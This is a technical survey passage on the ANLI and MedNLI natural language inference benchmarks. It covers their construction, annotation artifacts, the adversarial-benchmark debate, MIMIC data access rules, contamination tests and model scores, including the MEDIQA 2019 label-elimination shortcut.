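Nie and colleagues considered two explanations. The test examples might be so difficult that even a full model could do little more than use clues in the hypothesis, or the training data might be so poor that the model had learned nothing useful about how a premise and hypothesis relate. To decide between them, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MultiNLI. It scored 86.3% and 86.5% on the two halves, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, which together have nearly six times as many examples. They concluded that the training data was good and the test sets were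 very difficult.

The experiment shows that a model can learn inference from ANLI, although comparing RoBERTa with the weaker BERT makes the result look stronger than it is. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored 90.8% on the matched half of MultiNLI.

ANLI must contain annotation artifacts of its own, because the hypothesis-only model scored 10 to 16 points above chance. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than guessing, so the clues it had learned from those datasets didn't help on ANLI. One trained on ANLI alone scored between 41% and 51%, so ANLI's writers had left new clues. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation. For a model trained on ANLI, the hypothesis-only score is therefore a better baseline than 33%. RoBERTa's 48.9% on A2 is well above chance but only 2.6 points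 above the hypothesis-only model's 46.3%.

### Effects on other test sets

Training on ANLI made little difference to scores on SNLI and MultiNLI. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI with or without FEVER and ANLI in its training data, and its score on the matched half of MultiNLI rose from 90.8% to 91.0%. BERT lost about a point on each. Nie and colleagues reported new records on both datasets, with a best SNLI score of 92.9%, up from 91.6%. But RoBERTa had already beaten the old SNLI record without ANLI data, so ANLI contributed little to the new one.

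"Adversarial NLI: A New Benchmark for Natural Language Understanding" replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with ANLI while keeping the total number of examples the same. RoBERTa's accuracy on the A1 development set rose from 48.0% to 73.3%, and its SNLI and MultiNLI scores changed by no more than about 0.1 points. Adversarial examples could therefore replace some ordinary ones without harming performance on ordinary text.

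The NLI Stress Tests are sets of examples generated by rules, each aimed at a known weakness such as negation or antonyms. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data helped most with numerical reasoning, which ANLI's writers had used heavily, raising the score from 62.1% to 80.6%. Scores on the two antonym sets rose from 81.6% to 85.9% and from 77.2% to 82.1%. On the matched sets, RoBERTa's negation score rose only from 61.9% to 62.2%, and its score on pairs that share many words fell from 67.9% to 67.4%. These results don't support Nie and colleagues' description of ANLI as particularly useful for both. On the hard part of SNLI identified by Gururangan and colleagues, RoBERTa improved from 84.5% to 84.7%.

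### The dispute over adversarial test sets

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples that a target model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the target or by making different ones, because the examples that would reveal its errors never entered the test set. Researchers could deliberately produce a model that makes different errors, for instance by training it only on text that the target had not seen. The method can also exclude examples that test skills the target has already mastered, so the test would not reveal whether a later model lacked them.

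Bowman and Dahl would keep conventional benchmarks but make them harder or larger and label them more carefully. They see a use for adversarial writing in occasional competitions, where people would write examples aimed at the weaknesses of each of several systems and the organisers would compare how hard each system is to fool.

Bowman also coauthored an experimental study of the problem, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The study mostly used an automatic filter in place of human writers. The filter trains many weak classifiers on a target model's internal representations of the examples. It discards the examples that most of the classifiers get right and repeats this until few are left to discard. The study used 18 models in turn as the target.

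Most of these models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed depending on which model was used as the filter. All but the weakest models fell several places when the filter was based on the same pretrained model as they were. Annotators had also agreed less often on the remaining examples, so comparisons between models depended on the most disputed labels. Phang and colleagues note that some reordering is expected when all the scores are close to chance, since a few answers can then change the ranking.

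Because filtering old examples is different from asking people to write new ones, Phang and colleagues also tested the models on ANLI after training them only on SNLI and MultiNLI. About half the models scored at chance on A1. On A2 and A3, most scored at chance, apart from the largest versions of a newer model called DeBERTa, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. ANLI was therefore hard for models in general but especially hard for its target. Phang and colleagues had only two of ANLI's target models to study and drew no firm conclusion about adversarial writing. They advise researchers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a dataset's difficulty by its target's score.

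Kiela and colleagues call it "a very valid criticism" that nobody can collect examples against models that don't exist yet. They reply that a group of current models with different designs is a reasonable substitute if the models are already fairly good at the task. They also note that ANLI scores did not differ dramatically between models, and take this as a sign that dependence on the target model was not yet a serious problem.

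Similar scores are weak evidence for this, because selecting RoBERTa's errors could also have produced them by cancelling out its advantage over BERT. Williams and colleagues provide better evidence. They compared the predictions of five models with different designs and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.65 between the models, but only 0.36 to 0.47 with the correct labels. Training on the same NLI data may explain part of the similarity, but the models clearly shared many errors, so many of ANLI's examples expose weaknesses that are not specific to RoBERTa. The benchmark is still a poor way to rank models of similar strength, particularly if one of them is related to a target model.

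Critics also worry that adversarial examples depart from ordinary text. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that they may give too much weight to rare events, and that writers may concentrate on a few properties of the target model. ANLI's heavy use of numbers fits this warning. Numbers appear in 30% of A1's hypotheses, compared with 8% to 9% of MultiNLI's and 9% of FEVER's claims, which also come from Wikipedia. The hypotheses are ordinary in length, averaging just over ten words, like MultiNLI's, but such counts would not detect odd phrasing.

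Kiela and colleagues consider worst-case performance more important than average performance for systems that people will rely on in critical settings. They still recommend using both adversarial and ordinary data. In the question-answering research they cite, models trained only on adversarial examples did worse on ordinary ones, while models trained on both kept their performance.

The twenty-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues suggests that adversarial writing doesn't necessarily make data less varied. Hypotheses written against the updated model had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure than those written without a model, and contained fewer annotation artifacts. Their labels were somewhat harder to agree on, and 63% passed the label check, compared with 70% of the others. But the experiment measured how useful adversarial examples are for training, so it doesn't resolve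 Bowman and Dahl's objection to using them as a test.

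## How MedNLI was built and what it tests

Romanov and Shivade built MedNLI by repeating the SNLI procedure with doctors in place of crowd workers and sentences from hospital notes in place of photo captions. The examples were not written to fool a model, and they are hard mainly because they require medical knowledge. One use Romanov and Shivade had in mind was deciding from a patient's notes whether the patient meets the entry criteria for a clinical trial, which is similar to checking a statement against its source.

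### Premises from intensive-care notes

MedNLI's premises come from MIMIC-III, a research database of about 2.08 million clinical notes and other records from 38,597 patients, with names and real dates removed. The clinicians on the team recommended using the Past Medical History section of the notes because it allows the most useful inferences. A simple program found these sections by their headings, another split them into sentences, and Romanov and Shivade drew sentences at random.

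MedNLI's clinical notes come from MIMIC-III, which covers adults and newborns in intensive care. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) point out in *MedNLI Is Not Immune* that such records contain far more severe and complicated cases than the general population does. According to *MedNLI* (Shivade, 2019), the description published with the data, the notes belonged to patients who had died, a choice meant to reduce the risk to privacy.

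Each premise is a single sentence without the rest of the note. Premises average 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses 5.8, so both are usually shorter than ANLI's. Some premises use phrases such as "as noted above" to refer to text the hypothesis writer could not see. Others lost their content when the database's makers replaced names and dates with placeholders. The clinicians discarded sentences that no longer supported any useful inference, such as one that recorded only that something happened at the end of a certain month.

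### Instructions and labels

For each sentence, a clinician wrote one statement that was definitely true of the patient, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The clinicians were instructed to use only the sentence, their medical knowledge and common sense. For the sentence "Patient has type II diabetes", the sample answers were that the patient has a chronic condition (definitely true), has hypertension (possibly true) and has normal insulin levels without medication (definitely false). All three statements describe the same patient, just as each set of captions in SNLI describes the same photo.

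MedNLI's instructions allow annotators to use medical knowledge, so a statement counts as entailed if a doctor would conclude it from the premise. FEVER's annotators, by contrast, had to ignore their own knowledge. A model trained on MedNLI therefore learns to accept statements that depend on standard medical facts missing from the premise.

Romanov and Shivade first ran a pilot with two radiologists, who received 100 premises each. The radiologists discarded 16 premises and wrote three statements for each of the remaining 184, producing 552 pairs. Each then labelled the pairs the other had written. Their agreement was 0.78 by Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss' kappa but compares only two people.

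The kappa can be turned back into a plain percentage. The writers produced equal numbers of each label, so chance agreement was exactly 1/3, however the second person spread their answers. If *p* is the share of pairs on which the two agreed, then:

κ = (*p* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3), so *p* = 1/3 + 0.78 × 2/3 ≈ 0.85

The radiologists disagreed on about 15% of the 552 pairs, or roughly 80. In most of these cases, one chose "definitely true" and the other "maybe true". One was thinking of what generally holds, while the other imagined an exception, such as the patient lying or being pregnant.

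Two more clinicians, both medical residents, joined for the final dataset. Over six weeks, the four wrote 14,049 pairs from 4,683 premises. Romanov and Shivade did not have the time or money to collect a second label for each pair, so the only label is the one its writer intended. In ANLI, by comparison, two people besides the writer agreed with each test label.

If the final labels are like the pilot's, a second clinician would match about 85% of them. A model that scores well above 85% would then be better than a colleague at predicting what these four writers intended, but not necessarily better at medical inference. The 85% estimate is rough because the pilot involved only two people from one specialty.

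MedNLI has 11,232 training pairs, 1,395 development pairs and 1,422 test pairs, with the three labels in equal numbers. No premise appears in more than one set. Romanov and Shivade do not describe separating the writers in the same way, so a model could learn a clinician's writing habits from the training set and use them on the test set.

### What a reader has to know

Published examples from the dataset show how much a short sentence can demand.

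One premise in MedNLI is "ALT, AST, and lactate were elevated as noted above", and the hypothesis is "patient has abnormal lfts". The label is entailment. ALT and AST are enzymes that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged, and liver function tests (LFTs) measure them, among other things. The two sentences share no important word, so a reader who doesn't know the abbreviations can't connect them.

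Another premise describes a patient who has had type 1 diabetes for seven years, with "h/o DKA x 6 attributed to poor medication compliance" and a last A1c of 13.3%. The hypothesis is "The patient maintains strict glucose control", and the label is contradiction. The patient has had six episodes of diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous result of too little insulin. A1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and doctors commonly aim for around 7% in adults with diabetes. Either fact would be enough to reject the hypothesis, but only if the reader knows what the abbreviation or the number means.

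Pairs about drugs can be hard to classify as entailment or neutral. In one pair, the patient "Received GI cocktail for h/o GERD, esophageal spasm", and the hypothesis is that the patient received a proton pump inhibitor. Proton pump inhibitors are a standard treatment for GERD (acid reflux), but a GI cocktail is usually a mixture of an antacid and a local anaesthetic for quick relief. The sentence doesn't show whether the patient also received a proton pump inhibitor, so the label is neutral, but most of the 2018 models predicted entailment.

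Negation often takes a form specific to clinical notes. Doctors write "denied" for symptoms that a patient reports not having, so "Denied headache, sinus tenderness, or congestion" contradicts "Patient has headaches". But the note records only what the patient reported, and the patient could be wrong or lying. The radiologists in the pilot had disagreed over several exceptions, including this one.

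Some MedNLI labels are debatable even for a reader with medical knowledge. For example, the premise "She was not able to speak, but appeared to comprehend well" is labeled as entailing the hypothesis "Patient had aphasia". Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, and one form fits this description. But a patient in intensive care may also be unable to speak because of a breathing tube. A strict consistency checker should therefore reject the diagnosis as unsupported, but that answer would count as wrong on MedNLI.

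### The 2018 baselines

Romanov and Shivade tested four kinds of model. The simplest used 35 hand-made features, such as word overlap, the presence of negation words, and how close the two sentences' medical concepts are in a standard medical vocabulary. It scored 51.9% on the test set. The other three were neural networks. The bag-of-words model adds up the vectors that represent a sentence's words, regardless of order. InferSent processes each sentence's words in order and then compares the two sentences. ESIM also compares them word by word.

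The table shows their accuracy on the MedNLI test set, averaged over six runs. The last column shows results with word vectors trained first on Wikipedia and then on the notes in MIMIC-III, instead of general-purpose ones.

| Model | Trained on MedNLI | Trained on SNLI only | Trained on SNLI, then MedNLI | Trained on MedNLI, with clinical word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 70.2 | 48.4 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
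| InferSent | 73.5 | 49.3 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| ESIM | 73.1 | 50.3 | 70.6 | 74.8 |

Later models have scored much higher than these. InferSent was the best of the plain baselines, at 73.5%. ESIM does better than InferSent on SNLI, but it has twice as many parameters, and Romanov and Shivade suggest that it overfit MedNLI's small training set.

Romanov and Shivade also tested models trained only on general text, using SNLI and five separate genres of MultiNLI. Depending on the model and the source, accuracy was between 44% and 52%, which was 21 to 29 points lower than with training on MedNLI. SNLI has about 50 times as many training pairs as MedNLI, so a shortage of examples can't explain the difference. Training on captions, fiction or telephone calls was of limited use for clinical notes.

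Training on general text first and then on MedNLI helped a little in some combinations and hurt in others. The largest gains from any such method were 2.4 points for the bag-of-words model, 0.9 for InferSent and 0.3 for ESIM. The genre taken from the online magazine *Slate* was often the most useful source, although SNLI is several times larger.

Exposure to clinical language helped more. Word vectors trained on MIMIC-III alone improved all three models by 1.1 to 2.3 points, while vectors trained on nearly three times as much text from medical journal abstracts added at most 0.6. Hospital notes cover the same diseases as journal abstracts, but they are full of abbreviations and fragments rather than edited prose. However, the MIMIC-III vectors were trained on all of its notes, including those that supplied the test premises, so the models had been indirectly exposed to those premises, though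 not to the hypotheses or labels. The same applies to any later model trained on all of MIMIC-III.

Romanov and Shivade also tried to add medical knowledge from SNOMED CT, a vocabulary that links related medical concepts. Moving the vectors of directly linked concepts closer together lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 2.7 points. Telling the model which words to compare, based on the number of links between their concepts, raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The first method could use only direct links, and very few premises and hypotheses in MedNLI contain directly linked concepts. Romanov and Shivade take this as a sign that the inferences typically need several steps.

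### Where the models failed

Neutral was the hardest label for all the models, and most errors were confusions between neutral and entailment. The radiologists in the pilot had also disagreed mainly over which of these two labels applied, so some of these errors may reflect uncertain labels.

Romanov and Shivade sorted the errors into four broad types. The first is numerical reasoning. A reader should conclude from "WBC 12, Hct 41" that the white blood cell count is slightly raised, because the normal range ends at about 11, but most models predicted contradiction. A model has to learn which values are abnormal before it can draw the inference, and it can hardly do this without seeing similar values many times.

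Other errors come from a lack of world knowledge. Most models judged that an infant who "emerged with spontaneous cry" was stillborn, although the correct label is contradiction. Abbreviations also cause errors because clinicians often invent their own. "CP" can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy, and the premise "No CP or fevers" entails that the patient has no angina only if it means chest pain. The last type of error involves more narrowly medical knowledge, such as knowing that a depressed T-wave makes a heart tracing abnormal.

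Negation is also a typical source of error, although the models interpreted up to 75% of negations correctly. Other features of language, such as passive sentences and expressions of time, were rare in MedNLI, and examples with any of these features were no harder than the rest. ANLI's expert annotators recorded a much wider range of linguistic difficulties. A high score on MedNLI is therefore better evidence of medical knowledge than of skill with complicated sentences.

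### Three writing habits

Romanov and Shivade acknowledged that their procedure had produced annotation artifacts, even though the writers had medical training. The hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues had used scored 61.9 on MedNLI, higher than on MultiNLI and lower than on SNLI.

Herlihy and Rudinger repeated the test and also looked for the patterns themselves. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 62.6% on the test set, where guessing would score 33.3%. It correctly identified 73% of contradictions, 61% of neutral hypotheses and 54% of entailments. InferSent, which was also given the premise, had scored only 11 points higher. The hypothesis-only classifier beat every model that was given both sentences but trained only on general text, so learning how these four clinicians wrote helped more on this test than learning inference from general text.

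To find the telltale words, Herlihy and Rudinger calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

The value is 0 if a word is as common under that label as elsewhere. If the word appears only under that label, the value reaches its maximum, which is log₂ 3 (about 1.58) when the three labels are equally common. They added 50 to every count so that very rare words would not dominate the results.

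Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general or cautious terms such as "comorbidities", "possible" and "high risk". Neutral ones mentioned common conditions and behaviour, including obesity, joint pain and smoking. Contradictions described good health with phrases such as "normal vision", "normal head CT" and "no history of cancer". Each of the 15 strongest terms for a label appears in fewer than one in 200 of that label's hypotheses, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues. Length was not one of these clues, because the average for each of the three labels in MedNLI is between 5.2 and 5.6 words, whereas in SNLI entailed hypotheses tend to be shorter and neutral ones longer.

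Herlihy and Rudinger then proposed three habits that would explain these words and searched all 14,049 pairs for those habits. They used Medical Subject Headings, a catalogue that arranges medical terms from general to specific. Diabetes, for example, has the code C19.246, which places it under endocrine diseases (C19).

| Habit | How the search recognised it | Most common label | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
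| General term | The hypothesis names a broader category for something in the premise, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin | Entailment (45.2%) | 59.15 |
| Probable cause | The premise mentions a disease, drug, procedure or mental condition, and the hypothesis offers a plausible explanation, such as smoking or a drug overdose | Neutral (57.8%) | 111.05 |
| "Everything is fine" | The hypothesis repeats a term from the premise and adds a negation or a word such as "normal" or "healthy" | Contradiction (83.8%) | 874.71 |

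If a pattern had nothing to do with the label, each label would account for about a third of the pairs that fit the pattern. The χ² statistic measures how far the actual shares depart from this, and all three departures are far too large to be due to chance. But the patterns differ greatly in strength. Guessing "contradiction" for every hypothesis in which everything is fine would be right five times out of six, while guessing "entailment" for every hypothesis with a general term would be wrong more often than right.

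The χ² statistics can also be used to estimate roughly how common the patterns are. With three equally likely labels, χ² = *n*(3Σ*p*² − 1), where *n* is the number of pairs that fit the pattern and the *p*s are the shares of the three labels. For "everything is fine", this gives about 740 to 765 pairs, or 5% of the dataset, depending on how the other two labels divide the remainder. The other two patterns have at most about 410 and 940 pairs. Together, the pairs found for all three make up at most about 15% of MedNLI. The search recognised only certain catalogued terms and set phrases, so the patterns are probably more common than these figures.

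The instructions may have encouraged these patterns through their examples. "Chronic condition" is a general term for diabetes, and normal insulin levels without medication clearly suggest that everything is fine. Hypertension does not cause diabetes, but it is the sort of common condition that often appears in the neutral hypotheses. The patients' poor health also contributed, because the easiest false statement to write about someone in intensive care is that a test came back normal.

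For a factual consistency checker, the most worrying bias is the one against statements that everything is fine, because clinical notes and summaries contain many normal findings that the checker could wrongly reject.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Herlihy and Rudinger used an algorithm called AFLite to divide MedNLI into an easy part and a difficult part. AFLite first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of common-sense puzzles, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) later analysed it in more detail. It is the same kind of filter that Phang and colleagues applied to MultiNLI. On MedNLI it worked as follows:

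1. Represent each example by the average of its word vectors, here vectors trained on MIMIC-III's notes.
2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random selection of 5,620 examples, which is about two-fifths of the dataset. Each classifier then labels the examples that it did not train on.
3. Give each example a score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Move the examples with the highest scores to the easy part, up to 500 at a time, provided that they score above 0.75.
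5. Repeat with the remaining examples until fewer than 500 qualify or fewer than 5,620 are left. Whatever remains is the difficult part.

In the first pass, about 38 of the 64 classifiers judge each example. If 30 of them are right, it scores 0.79 and can move to the easy part. The reasoning is that if such crude classifiers can label an example reliably, it must contain a superficial clue. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so this version of the filter mostly detects clues in word choice.

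When the filter used only the hypotheses, the hypothesis-only classifier's score fell from 0.63 on the full test set to 0.40 on the difficult part, only slightly above the 0.37 that would come from always choosing that part's most common label. In a second version, where the filter and classifier also used the premise, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.40.

The first drop largely results from the method, since the filter removed the examples that one hypothesis-only classifier could solve, and the test then used another such classifier. The drop shows that the filter found the clues, but not how much a proper NLI model depends on them. The classifier that was given the premise doesn't show this either, because it was hardly performing inference. It treated the two sentences as a single collection of words and scored lower than the classifier without the premise, 0.51 against 0.63. Running a strong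 NLI model on both parts, as Gururangan and colleagues did for SNLI, would be a better test.

The size of the difficult part is also unclear. The hypothesis-only classifier scored 0.65 on the easy part, 0.40 on the difficult part and 0.63 overall. These scores imply that the difficult part is about a tenth of the test set, or roughly 110 to 165 examples, but the stopping rule should have left more than a third of the whole dataset in it. Herlihy and Rudinger released the identifiers of the examples in each part, so researchers with access to MedNLI can count them before relying on the division.

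### Proposed remedies

Filtering leaves less data and doesn't address the cause, so Herlihy and Rudinger also considered how to collect better examples. One possibility is an adversarial procedure like ANLI's. They doubt this would work on a large scale in medicine, because experts would have to check each example and their time is scarce and expensive.

*WinoGrande* gave writers randomly chosen words from WikiHow articles to work into their sentences. This may make writers rely less on stock ideas, but Herlihy and Rudinger expect that any such correction could introduce new artifacts.

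Herlihy and Rudinger prefer to change the writers' incentives. A busy doctor who has to produce three statements per sentence has good reason to write something correct but trivial, such as that a patient with diabetes has a chronic condition. They suggest designing the task so that it takes less mental effort and rewards informative inferences. Another option is to list inferences that would be useful for a particular purpose. Experts would then choose which of these follow from each premise, or indicate that they need more information. This would remove most of the freedom that lets habits develop, but the dataset would cover only the listed inferences. Herlihy and Rudinger tested none of these proposals.

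### Access to the data

MedNLI contains no patients' names, but it does contain sentences from real medical records. To obtain it through PhysioNet, a platform for sharing medical research data, researchers must register, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. The agreement limits use of the data to scientific research and forbids researchers to try to identify anyone or share access. Anyone who publishes results must publish the code. These duties continue after the agreement ends.

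The ban on sharing complicates tests of commercial language models, because a researcher normally has to send each example to the company's servers. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) explains that OpenAI used to store all inputs for use as training data, which violated the MIMIC agreement, so a 2022 study of GPT-3 could cover only a restricted set of clinical tasks. From January 2023, researchers could use OpenAI's models through a Microsoft service certified for health data.

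PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own interface. It suggested four alternatives, from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, some with particular settings. The current rules, in PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), no longer recommend any company. They apply to MIMIC-III and datasets derived from it, including MedNLI. A service must not retain the data, train on it or let its staff review it. Researchers are responsible for verifying this and must not use a service whose practices are unclear. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models on local machines, which is impossible for models whose developers don't release the weights.

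Researchers still test commercial models on MedNLI. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included it in a comparison of 56 models, 12 of them commercial. MedNLI was the only one of the paper's 11 source datasets without open public access. *HealMed* (2026) used a sample of MedNLI to test newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Two studies of related hospital data show what compliance involves. *EarlyDx* (2026) used GPT-5.5 through Microsoft's service with human review switched off, and Claude Opus 4.8 under an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of the data. It ran every other model on the researchers' own machines. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) sent its data to Google and OpenAI models only through cloud services that meet US health privacy rules. The restrictions therefore make such tests slower and more expensive but don't prevent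 them.

They also make results harder to reproduce. Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs their own approval, and in June 2026 PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of significant delays in handling applications. Under PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025), users in or connected to China, Russia and four other countries can't obtain certain controlled datasets. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) asks researchers to treat any model derived from MIMIC data as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. If developers follow this guidance, a hospital or company can't freely download a checker they trained on MedNLI.

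Restricted access makes a benchmark's test questions less likely to end up in language models' training data. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such leakage in 87 clinical tasks, including MedNLI, and found that most of the tasks did not seem to have been in the models' training data.

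## How models have scored on ANLI and MedNLI

In 2019, the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on all their data scored 44.4% on A3. In many later tests, researchers skip this training and instead describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples. A model tested this way can't pick up annotation artifacts from ANLI's training set, but it has to infer the boundaries between the three labels from the prompt.

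### Large language models on ANLI

OpenAI's GPT-3 did badly on ANLI in 2020. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3's developers concluded that NLI was difficult for general-purpose language models, and developers of later models rarely reported NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues wanted to find out whether the old benchmarks were too hard, too easy or still useful.

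They tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on the 1,200 development examples of A3. Three were Meta's Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three came from the French company Mistral. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The prompt listed the possible answers by letter, and the letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer.

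All six models did poorly on A3 without examples in the prompt. One example improved accuracy a great deal, examples beyond the first three or four added little, and accuracy levelled off at around ten examples. One example can hardly teach a model to reason, so it probably helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

Even with examples, none of the six models scored above 70% on A3, although the larger ones did far better than a BERT model trained for the task. The best models scored 80% to 90% on some of the study's other NLI datasets.

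In *The ROI of Small Examples*, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026) tested six newer models that do follow instructions. They report macro-F1, the average of three scores, one for each label, calculated from the model's false alarms and misses. On a balanced test set, macro-F1 is usually close to accuracy. The table shows each model's A3 score without examples and with the best prompt of up to 4,000 tokens.

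| Model | No examples | Best prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.0 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 60.5 | 64.1 |
| Phi-4 | 61.5 | 63.9 |

Without any examples, the three smallest models scored about as well as RoBERTa did after training on ANLI. The three larger models scored roughly 15 points higher.

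Neither study tested any of the strongest models of 2026, so the scores don't show whether A3 is hard for them. The scores do show that A3 was hard for base models in 2024 and is still hard for small and mid-sized models.

### Comparing prompts and training runs

Perez and colleagues used ANLI to study prompts rather than to rank models. Longer prompts take more compute, so they asked whether a prompt with a fixed number of tokens works better with a few long examples or many short ones. They sorted ANLI's training examples into four groups by length and built each prompt from a single group.

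Five of the six models scored best with a prompt from one of the two shorter groups. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, did best with 24 fairly short examples, while Phi-4-mini did best with one long example. Many of the differences between groups were only a point or two, and each figure is the best of several prompts, so the experiment gives little evidence about which length to choose for NLI. The same researchers found a much clearer advantage for short examples on an adversarial question-answering dataset.

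A benchmark can also help developers follow a model's progress during training. Madaan and colleagues trained two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens of text and tested them along the way. The larger one began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and passed the trained BERT model after about 500 billion.

The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose unevenly during training, however. The rank correlation between checkpoint order and accuracy, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before and about 0 if there is no trend, was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.77 on MultiNLI. The smaller model improved so slowly that the NLI datasets were of little use for comparing checkpoints close together in training.

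### Overlap with training data

ANLI has been public since 2019, so the internet text used to train a language model may include ANLI's test questions, a problem known as contamination. Madaan and colleagues looked for sequences of eight tokens that appear in both a test example and the training data. They scored each example's contamination as the percentage of its tokens that belong to such a sequence.

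They then chose a threshold, treated every example above it as contaminated, and calculated the estimated performance gain:

gain = accuracy on all examples − accuracy on uncontaminated examples

If a model had memorised answers, it should do worse on the uncontaminated examples, and the gain should be positive. Madaan and colleagues repeated the calculation with many thresholds.

Almost every ANLI example shared at least one eight-token sequence with the training data. At the strictest threshold the gain rose sharply, but hardly any uncontaminated examples remained for comparison. If only 20 remained, one answer would change the accuracy on them by five points. The gain also varied erratically as the threshold changed, and Madaan and colleagues concluded that contamination had not raised the scores.

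The overlap is unsurprising, because ANLI's passages come from Wikipedia, news sites and other public sources. Each label depends on a hypothesis that someone wrote for ANLI, so training on a passage alone doesn't give a model the answer. It could still help a little, for instance by supplying facts that the passage leaves out.

The method is worse at detecting leaked answers. ANLI's passages are several times longer than its hypotheses, so the contamination score depends mostly on the passage. If the training data contained a hypothesis and its label, the score might hardly change. Searching for the hypotheses separately would be a better test. A search for exact sequences would also miss paraphrases and translations.

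The calculation requires access to the training data, so Madaan and colleagues could apply it only to the two models they had trained themselves. The smaller model still scored at chance on SNLI and MultiNLI, so it offers little evidence either way. The results don't rule out contamination in the released Llama and Mistral models, or in newer models.

### The MEDIQA 2019 competition

The highest published accuracy associated with MedNLI is 98.0%, but it was measured on a different test set and was partly due to a shortcut. *Overview of the MEDIQA 2019 Shared Task on Textual Inference, Question Entailment* (Ben Abacha, Shivade and Demner-Fushman, 2019) describes a public competition in which teams trained on MedNLI and labelled 405 new pairs. Of the 43 teams that entered the NLI part, 17 also submitted a paper about their system, and the top three of those 17 scored 98.0%, 96.6% and 93.8%.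 InferSent, the best of the 2018 models, scored 71.4%.

Most teams started from BERT or a related model and combined the predictions of several models. Some also exploited the way clinicians had written the data. Every premise appears in three pairs, one for each label, so a system can rule out labels it has already given to the premise's other pairs.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2019), in *WTMED at MEDIQA 2019*, explain how the winning team did it. Suppose a model gives the three hypotheses for one premise these probabilities:

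| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the system judged each hypothesis separately, it would label the first two as entailment, but the dataset's design requires all three to have different labels. There are six ways to assign them. The system adds up the three probabilities for each and chooses the assignment with the highest total. Here, entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order, add up to 1.80, while swapping the first two labels gives 1.60. The system therefore labels the second hypothesis neutral.

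The team's other method was to train a small neural network to resolve the conflicts. They also gave the network each hypothesis's position within its group, in case the order followed a pattern. Ben Abacha and colleagues report that using position significantly improved the winning system's results, although it has nothing to do with medicine or inference.

Elimination removes the hardest part of the task. In Romanov and Shivade's pilot, the radiologists disagreed mainly about whether a statement was definitely true or only possibly true. A system that sees both statements together only has to decide which is more certain, not how certain a statement must be to count as definitely true. This may be how the winners reached 98% on a task where two radiologists agreed about 85% of the time.

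It is hard to say exactly how many points the shortcut added. *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (Nam, Yoon and Jung, 2019), by the team that came fifth, reports 82.6% on MedNLI's own test set when labelling each pair separately, and 90.6% in the competition when labelling the pairs in groups. The two test sets may differ in difficulty, so grouping may not explain the whole eight-point difference. The winning team had also moved to a larger model and retrained it on all of MedNLI, including the development and test sets.

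A factual consistency checker can't use elimination, because any number of the statements in a generated summary might be supported. It has to judge each one on its own. The lower scores on MedNLI's own test set, where models label pairs separately, therefore better indicate how such a checker would perform.

### Clinical language models

The table shows accuracy on MedNLI's test set of 1,422 pairs for single models that judged each pair separately. BioBERT is a version of BERT trained further on biomedical journal articles. MT-DNN is another version, trained further on general language tasks, including NLI.

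| Model | Training before MedNLI | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General text | 77.5 | Nam and colleagues |
| BERT | General text | 79.7 | Wu and colleagues |
| BioBERT | Journal articles | 79.0 | Nam and colleagues |
| BioBERT | Journal articles | 80.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| BioBERT | Journal articles, SNLI, MultiNLI | 82.6 | Nam and colleagues |
| MT-DNN with added features | General language tasks | 81.7 | Wu and colleagues |
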